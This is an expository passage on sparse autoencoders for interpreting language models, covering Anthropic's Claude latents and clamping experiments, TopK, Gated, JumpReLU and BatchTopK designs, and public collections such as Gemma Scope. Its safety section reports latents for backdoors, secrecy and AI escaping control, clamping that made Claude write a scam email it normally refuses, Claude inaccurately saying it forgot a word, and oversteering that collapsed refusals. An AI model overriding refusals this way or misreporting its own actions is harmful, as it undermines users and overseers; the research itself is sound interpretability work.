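A program can recognise Arabic script by its character codes, but no such test exists for a concept like neuroscience. Templeton and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text fitted a latent's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). It rated about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, which the researchers chose for their simple interpretations.

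One of the four was latent 34M/31164353, the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, and some weaker ones were on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. The ratings show that the bridge is present when the latent is strongly active, but not that the latent is active whenever the bridge comes up, which the researchers found much harder to measure. As a basic check, they tested the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and this latent had the highest average activity in each.

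Other latents responded to more abstract properties. One latent in the smallest dictionary was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme programs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

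These examples were hand-picked, so the researchers also used automated interpretation to compare 100 random latents with 100 random MLP neurons. The latents scored significantly higher on average. The researchers also checked whether the latents just duplicated neurons from earlier layers. For 82% of the latents they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

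### The Golden Gate Bridge experiment

Templeton and colleagues tested whether the latents affect the model's behaviour by holding one latent at a fixed value while the model ran, which they call clamping. They applied the error-preserving edit at every token and expressed the clamped value as a multiple of the latent's highest activity in the SAE's training data.

When the researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had named the latent based only on the texts that activated it, and the test prompt did not normally activate it, so the effect is separate evidence for the label.

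The experiment shows that the direction can make the model write about the bridge. It is weaker evidence about what the latent does at its ordinary strength, because the edit set the latent to ten times the highest value it reached on the SAE's training data. The researchers typically needed values outside the normal range to get interesting results, perhaps because a latent is usually active together with related ones. At around 100 times the maximum, the output typically broke down, for instance into endless repetition of one token.

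Setting the code-error latent to three times its maximum made the model predict an error message for a correct program. Setting it to minus five times its maximum made the model predict the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault. When the researchers also added a prompt for a new line of code, the model rewrote the program correctly, although this result was sensitive to the exact wording of the prompt.

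An experiment with latents at their ordinary strength gives better evidence about the model's own computation. The researchers gave Claude the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", switched off each active latent in turn, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects, so a list of the most active latents would have been a poor guide to which ones affected the answer. Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other prompts, they mostly found latents tied to the wording of the input or to the output.

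### Safety-related latents and the warnings about them

Anthropic hoped SAEs would help make AI systems safer, so its researchers searched for latents connected with harmful behaviour. They found latents for security flaws in code, hidden backdoors, racist slurs, flattery, secrecy, scam emails and biological weapons. Others were active on passages about betrayal after gaining power, or about hiding one's strength.

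Clamping several of these produced the matching behaviour:

- With the latent for unsafe code at five times its maximum, the model wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text.
- With the flattery latent at five times its maximum, it called a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" an "unmatched genius".
- With the scam latent at ten times its maximum, it wrote a scam email, although it normally refused the request.

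In another test, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude ordinarily replied that it had done so, which is impossible because the word is still in the text it reads. Just before this reply, a latent for internal conflict was active. When the researchers clamped this latent to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. The researchers had not thought to look for internal conflict beforehand, so the example suggests that SAEs, unlike probes, can be used to find concepts that researchers did not anticipate.

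Templeton and colleagues caution against reading much into these results. A model trained on human writing has seen many stories about liars, flatterers and killer robots, so features for them are unsurprising. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are three different things. The same caution applies to the finding that questions to Claude about itself activated latents for ghosts, for confinement and for AI that escapes human control. These latents may be active simply because the model is about to explain that it is harmless, or that it has no emotions.

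The paper states that it does not show any latent to be useful for safety, only that many seem plausibly useful. The researchers thought it more informative to study when the latents are active, for instance while a model gives dangerous advice. They also considered how an SAE could mislead them. It might group fine-grained concepts about dishonesty arbitrarily, or a latent might have effects that its activating texts do not suggest. In a few cases they compared latents with directions computed from the same handful of examples and mostly found the latents better for steering, but they did not test rival methods rigorously.

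### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

About two weeks later, in June 2024, OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which describes an SAE with 16 million latents trained on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4. The researchers used the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model, where they expected to find many features not yet specialised for predicting the next token. They also trained SAEs on the much smaller GPT-2 small and released these with their code.

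Their main change was to drop the L1 penalty. The encoder computes an input for every latent, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})), \qquad L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

Here $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is a learned constant, which the decoder adds back. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced the TopK rule in 2013. It lets researchers set the sparsity directly by choosing $k$, whereas with an L1 penalty they have to try different weights $\lambda$ until they get the L0 they want, which makes it awkward to compare two SAEs at the same sparsity.

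TopK does not solve the problem of dead latents. A latent that is never among the $k$ largest does not contribute to the reconstruction, so the ordinary loss gives training no reason to change it. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents. They made two changes. They started training with the encoder equal to the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent at first reads the direction it writes, and they added an auxiliary loss:

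$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}$$

The vector $e$ is the part of the activation that the live latents failed to reconstruct, and $\hat{e}$ is a reconstruction of $e$ from a fixed number of dead latents, those with the largest inputs. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much this second reconstruction counts in training. Training thus adjusts dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE were dead. By the same test, 35% were dead in Anthropic's 4-million-latent SAE, though it was trained on a different model.

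### How the error falls with size

Gao and colleagues also found a power law between compute and reconstruction error, but they doubted that it was the right way to choose an SAE's size. A larger dictionary can reach a low error more easily because it has more latents to choose from, and researchers want good latents, not reconstructions for their own sake. So they also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so doubling the dictionary required about 1.6 times as many tokens. This trend cannot continue forever, because each latent would have less and less data to learn from.

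For SAEs trained in this way on GPT-4, the researchers fitted a single formula for the error as a function of the number of latents $n$ and the number of active latents $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The error is 1 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation, so variance explained is one minus the error. The second term does not depend on $n$, so it sets a floor on the error regardless of the number of latents. With $k = 32$, the formula gives an error of about 0.36 for 1 million latents and 0.30 for 16 million, and the floor is 0.20. With $k = 128$ and 16 million latents, the error is 0.23 and the floor is 0.18. The researchers had not expected a floor and suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, that sparse sums of directions capture poorly. The formula holds only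 for small $k$, since reconstruction becomes trivial when $k$ approaches the number of dimensions.

With $k$ held constant, SAEs trained on larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found similar power laws for TopK SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts. For astronomy abstracts with $k = 16$, the error was $0.61\,n^{-0.12}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. If that trend held, halving the error would take more than 300 times as many latents.

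### What the reconstruction lost

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows, so this does not mean GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities, but the degradation is substantial for an SAE of that size.

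The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss by the older measure, which uses zeroed activations as the baseline. Gao and colleagues considered this measure misleading for the residual stream. Zeroing the whole stream removes nearly everything the model has computed so far and makes the loss extremely high, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high percentage.

They also argued that better reconstruction at a given sparsity is not always an improvement. An infinitely large dictionary could contain a latent for every possible direction and reconstruct each activation perfectly with one latent, without finding any structure. So they added other tests. In one, they checked how well the best single latent could do each of 61 labelled classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment or language. In another, they switched off one latent at a time in GPT-2 small and measured how widely the effect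 spread over the possible next tokens. By their measure, switching off a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the tokens, compared with 60% for an individual coordinate of the residual stream. Larger dictionaries generally did better on these tests.

Gao and colleagues report that a large fraction of the random activations they looked at, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic". They also point out that a description can match every example of a latent's activity and still be too broad. Their example is a neuron that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" would get a high score for this neuron under the automated method of 2023.

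### Why the L1 penalty shrinks values

The SAEs for Claude had an L1 penalty, and Templeton and colleagues thought that the resulting shrinkage significantly harmed them. A single latent is enough to show the cause. Suppose its direction has length 1, does not overlap with the other active directions, and should have the value $a$ for a perfect reconstruction. The SAE chooses $z$ to minimise

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

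Setting the derivative $-2(a - z) + \lambda$ to zero gives

$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

If $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best value is zero. Otherwise the latent is active, but its value is too small by $\lambda/2$. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, where the SAE outputs ½ although it could reconstruct the activation perfectly. In the earlier triangle example, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the values fell by 0.1 instead of 0.05 because the two directions overlapped.

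The penalty lowers every active latent by the same amount, so weak latents lose a larger share of their value. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a value of 3.0 falls by about 3% and a value of 0.4 by 25%. To compensate, Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey proposed learning a scaling factor for each latent after training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues objected that the penalty may also have led the SAE to learn worse directions, which rescaling cannot correct.

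An experiment by Gao and colleagues supports this objection. They took trained SAEs, kept the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed, and computed the latent values that would give the best reconstruction. The values rose on average for SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them, but not for TopK SAEs. The correction closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two kinds of SAE, so shrinkage alone cannot explain why TopK did better.

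### Google DeepMind's Gated and JumpReLU SAEs

The researchers at Google DeepMind who developed the Gated SAE, in April 2024, started from the observation that an encoder does two jobs. It decides which latents are active, and it estimates how strong they are. The penalty is needed for the decision but distorts the estimate. The Gated SAE therefore computes the two separately:

$$z = \mathbf{1}[\pi > 0] \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$$

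For each latent, $\pi$ is the input to the gate and $u$ is the input that sets the strength. The bracket equals 1 if $\pi$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Both inputs use the same direction and differ only in scale and offset, which avoids doubling the size of the encoder.

Training the gate takes some care, because its output jumps from 0 to 1. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so ordinary gradient-based training cannot tell in which direction to adjust the gate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a loss with three terms:

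$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i) + \|x - \hat{x}_{\mathrm{gate}}\|_2^2$$

The L1 penalty applies only to the gate inputs, not to the strengths $u$. On its own, this penalty would push every gate shut. The third term prevents this by penalizing errors in $\hat{x}_{\mathrm{gate}}$, a second reconstruction made by passing the positive gate inputs through a frozen copy of the decoder. The copy is frozen so that the shrunken gate inputs do not influence the decoder's directions.

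They tested Gated SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. A training step takes up to 50% more compute than for an ordinary SAE, so they gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. In typical settings, Gated SAEs needed half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction, and shrinkage disappeared. In a small study, raters who did not know which type of SAE each latent came from found latents from the two types about equally interpretable.

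Because both inputs of a Gated SAE share a direction, the whole encoder is equivalent to an ordinary one with a different activation function. This function passes a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and returns zero otherwise:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In July 2024, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, used this function directly. The SAE learns the thresholds during training, and the penalty is on L0 itself, the number of active latents. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), which uses SAEs of this kind, writes the loss as

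$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_0$$

where $\|z\|_0$ counts the latents that are not zero. The single-latent calculation shows why this avoids shrinkage. An active latent now costs $\lambda$ whatever its value, so there is nothing to gain from making it smaller. The best active value is exactly $a$. Leaving the latent off adds an error of $a^2$, so it is worth keeping if $a$ is greater than $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

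The count has the same problem as the gate, since its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used straight-through estimators, which replace the missing derivative with an artificial slope when computing weight updates. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately at a given sparsity than Gated and TopK SAEs. TopK had performed best overall in OpenAI's comparisons, but the two companies used different models and training procedures, so their results do not settle which rule is better in general.

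### BatchTopK and an example with two tokens

TopK uses exactly $k$ latents for every token, even though some tokens presumably carry more information than others. Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal" and suggested fixing only the average number of latents per token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (December 2024) does this by pooling the latent inputs of all $N$ tokens in a training batch and keeping the $N \times k$ largest.

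Suppose a dictionary has three latents and a batch has two tokens, A and B. The encoder gives A the latent inputs $(3.0, 1.2, 0.4)$ and B the inputs $(0.9, 0.8, 0.1)$. The different rules keep the following values:

| Rule | Token A | Token B | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (3.0, 1.2, 0.4) | (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) | 3 |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | (3.0, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0) | 1 |
| BatchTopK, average of 1 | (3.0, 1.2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |
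| JumpReLU, $\theta = 1.0$ | (3.0, 1.2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |

All six inputs are positive, so ReLU keeps them all and any sparsity has to come from the L1 penalty. If the inputs are the true strengths, the directions do not overlap and $\lambda = 1$, the best values under the penalty would be $(2.5, 0.7, 0)$ and $(0.4, 0.3, 0)$. The penalty would set two latents to zero and make the other four too small. The other rules do not change the values they keep.

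TopK must keep exactly one active latent per token, so it discards the 1.2 from token A but keeps the weaker 0.9 from token B. BatchTopK keeps two latents from A and none from B. If the directions do not overlap, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded values, which is 2.25 for TopK and 1.62 for BatchTopK. BatchTopK has the lower total error, but its reconstruction contains nothing specific to token B.

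BatchTopK and JumpReLU give the same result here only because of the tokens in this batch. If B shared a batch with a token C whose inputs were $(0.5, 0.2, 0.1)$, the two largest values would be B's 0.9 and 0.8, and B would have two active latents instead of none. Latents whose activity depends on unrelated texts would be awkward to interpret, so BatchTopK SAEs switch to a fixed threshold after training. The threshold is the smallest surviving value in each batch, averaged over many batches. For the batches A–B and B–C, the smallest surviving values are 1.2 and 0.8, so the threshold would be 1.0. The SAE then works exactly like the JumpReLU in the table.

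BatchTopK reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did for every $k$ tested. It also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but when the reconstructions replaced the model's activations, BatchTopK degraded next-token prediction less than JumpReLU only at $k = 16$.

### Which rules later work uses

Google DeepMind used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, its 2024 public collection of SAEs, and *The Knowledge Microscope* used the same rule on MLP activations in February 2025. In March 2025, *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* used TopK because it is easier to train than ReLU with a penalty and reconstructs better. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) used BatchTopK for every SAE, with a fixed threshold after training. All of these SAEs drop the L1 penalty on latent values. Matryoshka SAEs, a later variant, also change how the dictionary is organised.

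Lamsiyah and colleagues list several newer rules, including one that estimates how complex each input is and sets the number of active latents accordingly. They also report a 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues on artificial data with 128 known directions. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the directions with $k = 20$ active latents but only 23.4% with $k = 50$. Researchers can't check recovery this way in a real language model, where the directions aren't known, and a larger $k$ would normally make the reconstruction look better.

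## From 2024: Public collections and the groups that use them

Claude and GPT-4 are proprietary, so outside researchers could read about their dictionaries but could not experiment with them. Most dictionaries for open models covered either a very small model or a single layer. In July 2024, Google DeepMind released a much broader set for its open Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. Most of the SAEs come in several versions with different sparsity, and counting each version separately gives over 2,000.

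### What the main collections cover

Gemma Scope provides separate SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters (2B and 9B). Lieberum and colleagues wanted this coverage so that others could follow a computation through the model. An SAE for one layer can show that a feature is present there, but not which earlier features produced it.

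Similar collections followed. Llama Scope, from Fudan University and partners, covers Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind announced in December 2025, covers the newer Gemma 3 models. Two more collections came from Alibaba in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents SAEs for seven models, with examples of their use in model development. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection called Qwen3-Instruct SAE.

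Most of these SAEs take the activations of base models as their input. Base models are trained only to predict text, and a chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and answer users.

| Collection | Group | Models | Places covered | Training rule | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, base; three layers each of 27B base and 9B chat | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; residual stream only for 27B and 9B chat | JumpReLU | Not public |
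| Llama Scope (2024) | Fudan University and partners | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | TopK | Public (SlimPajama) |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B, base and chat | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | JumpReLU | Not public; public prompts for the chat versions |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Alibaba | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, six base and one chat | Residual stream | TopK | Not public |
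| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Alibaba and Beijing Institute of Technology | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, chat; nine layers of 8B chat | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; residual stream only for 8B | JumpReLU | Public (FineWeb-Edu) |

Smaller releases include OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small, published in June 2024, and SAEs for Llama models from EleutherAI and the interpretability company Goodfire. One of Goodfire's SAEs covers a single layer of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than any in the table. He and colleagues promised to release the code and weights for Qwen3-Instruct SAE "in the coming months".

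Gemma Scope 2 differs from its predecessor in more than size. It also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, and models that span several layers, both intended for tracing computations. The SAEs have a new penalty:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^*}\left(\|z\|_0 - L_0^*\right)^2$$

Here $L_0^*$ is the target number of active latents. As with TopK, researchers choose the sparsity directly, but a token can still use more or fewer latents than the target. Latents that were active more often had tended to be slightly less interpretable. By adding a strong penalty on very common latents, McDougall and colleagues could eliminate all latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

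They also gave a few SAEs a short final phase of training that rewards the SAE for keeping the language model's predictions the same when its reconstruction replaces the activation. This should favour latents that matter to the model, but it also makes a latent's sensible effect on the output weaker evidence than it was for earlier SAEs.

### What the training costs

Lieberum and colleagues report that Gemma Scope required more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Google DeepMind (2024) put the compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of activations to disk. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer of the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes.

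The team estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the language model again to regenerate them. Storing the activations also made it easy to retrain an SAE with different settings.

Training a single SAE takes far less compute. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, a training step for an SAE with 131,072 latents took 45 milliseconds and processed 4,096 activations. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours.

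By a rough calculation, one GPU could train a smaller dictionary in a little under six hours. The narrowest SAEs that He and colleagues trained on Qwen3-1.7B have about 16,000 latents, and the model's residual stream has 2,048 numbers per token, so the encoder and decoder together have about 67 million weights. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations for 5 billion tokens. The estimate assumes that the GPU sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second.

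But the GPU must also run the language model to produce the activations, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Running all of Qwen3-1.7B takes about 47 hours, or half that if the SAE reads a middle layer. Producing the activations thus takes several times as much computation as training the SAE itself, so it is more efficient to train many SAEs on the same activations. The collection by He and colleagues used 14 GPUs. A university group can train one SAE for a small model, as the runs of under an hour on Pythia had shown in 2023, but a full collection for a larger model is a much larger project.

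Models that span layers need even more computing resources. In the multi-layer models of Gemma Scope 2, latents in one layer also write to later layers, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced the resources needed by starting from trained single-layer SAEs, choosing latents from each layer and skipping those that duplicated a latent from an earlier one.

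### Using a released dictionary

Someone who uses a released dictionary avoids nearly all of this cost. The usual tool is SAELens, an open-source Python library. The download page for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* gives a command that needs only the names of the collection and one SAE in it, and returns that SAE with its settings. The user also loads the language model and feeds the SAE activations from the exact place in the model where it was trained. Another open-source library, dictionary_learning, is useful mainly for training new SAEs.

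A user of Gemma Scope's 2,000 SAEs has to choose a layer, a place in the layer, a dictionary size and a sparsity. There is no agreed best choice, and latent 500 in one SAE is unrelated to latent 500 in another. Memory is less of a problem, because the SAE and the language model can run with 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the 32-bit numbers used in training. Lieberum and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference.

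The next step is to find a latent for the concept of interest. *Qwen-Scope* describes two methods. The user can search automatic descriptions of the latents, or run texts with and without the concept through the SAE and look for the latents whose average values differ most between the two sets. The second method works for concepts that the automatic descriptions miss, but, like a linear probe, it needs labelled examples.

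Many users then look up the latent on Neuronpedia, a website by Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom with interactive pages for the latents of both Gemma Scope collections. Each page shows texts that activate the latent. As with Anthropic's Arabic-script latent, it is important to read texts that activate it weakly as well as those that activate it strongly, and to try new sentences that should and should not activate it.

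An experiment by He and colleagues illustrates the final step, testing what the latent does. They looked for a latent that makes Qwen3 chat models refuse requests. They wrote one harmful request and a refusal to it, listed the latents active on at least five tokens of the refusal, tried each one, and kept the most effective, which for the 4B model was latent 6848 at layer 19. They then steered the model by adding the latent's decoder direction at every token except the first.

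On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests, the 4B model's refusals of unsafe requests rose from 69% to 95%, but its refusals of safe requests also rose, from 3% to 52%. The latent therefore makes the model refuse more in general, as intended, but it would be a poor safety filter. When the researchers added too much of the direction, refusals of unsafe requests fell to almost zero.

With a randomly chosen latent, the model refused only 2% of the unsafe requests. This shows that the choice of latent matters, but the scoring makes the result hard to interpret. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so nonsense caused by steering would count as not refusing. To choose the layer, He and colleagues had computed a refusal direction from average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They did not compare steering with that direction to steering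 with the latent, so the experiment does not show whether the SAE was needed.

### Who uses the collections

The 138 studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed give some idea of what researchers do with SAEs. The survey assigns each study one main topic:

| Main topic | Studies | Examples of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for working with latents | 33 | Automatic descriptions, tests of their accuracy |
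| SAE design | 28 | BatchTopK, nested dictionaries |
| Circuits and reasoning | 20 | How a model handles grammatical agreement |
| Safety and alignment | 17 | Refusal, removing dangerous knowledge |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 12 | Detecting answers that the sources do not support |
| Speech and multimodal models | 12 | The speech recogniser Whisper |
| Linguistic structure | 8 | Verb tense, writing systems |
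| Text analysis | 8 | Topic modelling, detecting machine-written text |

The 61 studies in the first two rows are about SAEs and how to work with them, so a large part of the research is still about the tool itself. Work on speech and multimodal models grew fastest, from one study in 2025 to eleven in 2026.

At least 64 of the 138 studies used or compared existing dictionaries without offering a new design as their main contribution. The most common use of such dictionaries was describing latents (64 studies), followed by editing a model or building a new system (55). Only 7 studies used them to trace how one part of a computation depends on another, although this was a main reason for Gemma Scope's broad coverage. A study can appear in more than one of these counts. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the counts describe only the studies they selected, not how common each kind of work is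 in the field.

The method has also spread to protein models, which process sequences of amino acids much as language models process words. IBM Think describes an MIT study, led by Onkar Singh Gujral, in which researchers trained SAEs on several layers of the protein model ESM and compared the latents with known protein families and standard terms for protein function. This is a firmer check than a label invented by a person or language model. The latents scored higher than the model's neurons in every layer tested. That is encouraging for drug research, where companies want to know why a model favours a molecule, but neurons are an easy baseline to beat. In medicine, Lamsiyah and colleagues list a system that assigns medical codes and a study in which researchers steered medical language models to investigate bias. The coding system uses an SAE to make its own predictions interpretable,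 so it does not explain how an existing model works.

### Reliance on a few models

Public collections also influence which models researchers study. In an appendix, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe six experiments in detail, one of which uses artificial data. Each of the other five uses Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B or a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and one also uses GPT-2 small. The six experiments are a hand-picked sample, but the Gemma and Llama models probably recur because they have had public dictionaries since 2024.

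Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Papers that use the same SAE also share its errors. If a Gemma Scope SAE has no latent for some concept, every study that relies on it will miss that concept, and agreement among those studies will not reveal the gap.

The layers a collection covers can also affect comparisons between methods. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark for steering the output language of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. SAEs were available at only five layers, whereas directions computed directly from activations could come from any layer. The direct method scored higher, but Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the difference cannot be attributed to the SAEs alone, because the available layers and how they were chosen also differed.

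Because the training data are undisclosed, users of Gemma Scope or Qwen-Scope cannot look up how often a concept occurs in them. They therefore cannot tell whether a concept lacks a latent because it is rare in the training text or because the model does not represent it in a form that a latent can capture.

The training data also affect how well the SAEs work on other kinds of text. Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma 2 SAEs on text like that used for the first Gemma models, which is mostly English. Of the types of text they tested, replacing the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions harmed performance most on Europarl, a multilingual collection, and least on formulaic mathematics problems. They suspect the SAEs did poorly on Europarl because the training text was mostly English. Llama Scope and Qwen3-Instruct SAE used open data, so a user could check such an explanation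 for those SAEs by counting how much of the text is in each language.

### From base models to chat models

Most early public dictionaries were trained on base models, although most people use chat models. How well such a dictionary works on a chat model depends on how much chat training changes the activations. Earlier work by Connor Kissane and colleagues had suggested that SAEs usually transfer from base to chat models, and Lieberum and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B. They had the chat model write 1,024 responses, then replaced its activations with reconstructions from either base-model SAEs or SAEs trained on the chat model. Both kinds increased the loss only a little, and the base-model SAEs increased it slightly more.

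The base-model SAEs did less well on variance explained. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, but also adds some new ones that have little influence on next-token prediction. Base-model SAEs would fail to reconstruct these new features, but this would barely affect the loss. If so, a base-model dictionary is a reasonable choice for general language features but risky for behaviour that arises in chat training, since it may lack the relevant latents.

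Researchers have trained SAEs for chat models on activations from different kinds of text. For Gemma Scope's chat SAEs, the researchers wrapped ordinary training documents in conversation markers. The SAEs from He and colleagues were trained using educational web pages, although the team chose chat models because these are closer to everyday use. McDougall and colleagues instead took base-model SAEs and continued training them on conversations, which combined user prompts from two public datasets with responses from the Gemma models. Of the three approaches, using conversations comes closest to how people use a chat model, and starting from a base SAE makes each chat SAE easy to compare with it.

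### Differences in preparation

Collections that cover the same place in a model can be hard to compare when their training activations were prepared differently. Gemma Scope leaves out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. *Qwen-Scope* drops activation vectors of extreme length, which in some models occur mostly at the first token. An SAE's latents mean little on kinds of activations that were missing from its training data. A user who averages latent values over whole prompts, including the first token, might therefore pick a latent that only reflects how unusual that token's activations are.

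Reconstruction error varies even among the tokens an SAE was trained on. Lieberum and colleagues found that it is near zero on the first few tokens of a text and then rises quickly. Tests on very short prompts can therefore make an SAE look better than it is on ordinary documents.

"Attention output" also has two meanings. Gemma Scope's SAEs take as input the outputs of the attention heads before the layer's final linear step combines them, while the SAEs of He and colleagues take the result of that step. The latents of the two collections are therefore directions in different spaces.

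The scale of latent values also differs between dictionaries. Raising a latent's value by 5 moves the activation by 5 if its decoder direction has length 1, but by 10 if another dictionary stores the same direction with length 2. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record the decoder lengths and how they convert steering strength into a change in the activation.

Such differences can make published results seem to conflict. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstructions of the residual stream damaged predictions more than those of attention or MLP outputs, because all later layers depend on the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues found the same for Gemma 3, but He and colleagues report that attention reconstructions recovered the model's performance least well. The disagreement may reflect differences between the models, the measurements or both. The two Google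 DeepMind papers give the absolute rise in loss, whereas He and colleagues describe how much of the original performance the model recovers. If their figure is a share of the rise in loss caused by removing the activations altogether, it would favour the residual stream, which is why Gao and colleagues considered that measure misleading.

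## 2024–2026: Different training runs find different features

Google DeepMind trained over 2,000 SAEs for Gemma 2, each with its own latents. If a language model has a definite set of features, good SAEs should find largely the same ones. A larger SAE should find the features a smaller one finds, plus some rarer ones, and two training runs that differ only in their random starting values should produce the same latents. Sharkey and colleagues relied on this reasoning when they compared SAEs in 2022.

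From 2024 on, researchers tested these expectations on language models and found that the learned features differed considerably between training runs. Some of this variation comes from the sparsity objective and some from the random initialization. Some may also come from features that do not correspond to a single direction.

### Splitting and merging

Feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues named in 2023, is the mildest case. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small dictionary with one latent for punctuation marks. A larger dictionary may instead have separate latents for periods, commas and question marks, and none for punctuation in general.

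Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a split of this kind in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs. Latent 7112 is active on tokens starting with lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens starting with capital "L". They trained a probe on the most useful latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on, and counted a split if adding a latent clearly improved the probe. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

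Chanin and colleagues do not consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find and either level of detail can be useful. Bussmann and colleagues are more worried, because the language model may use the general category and researchers will not find it in the large dictionary.

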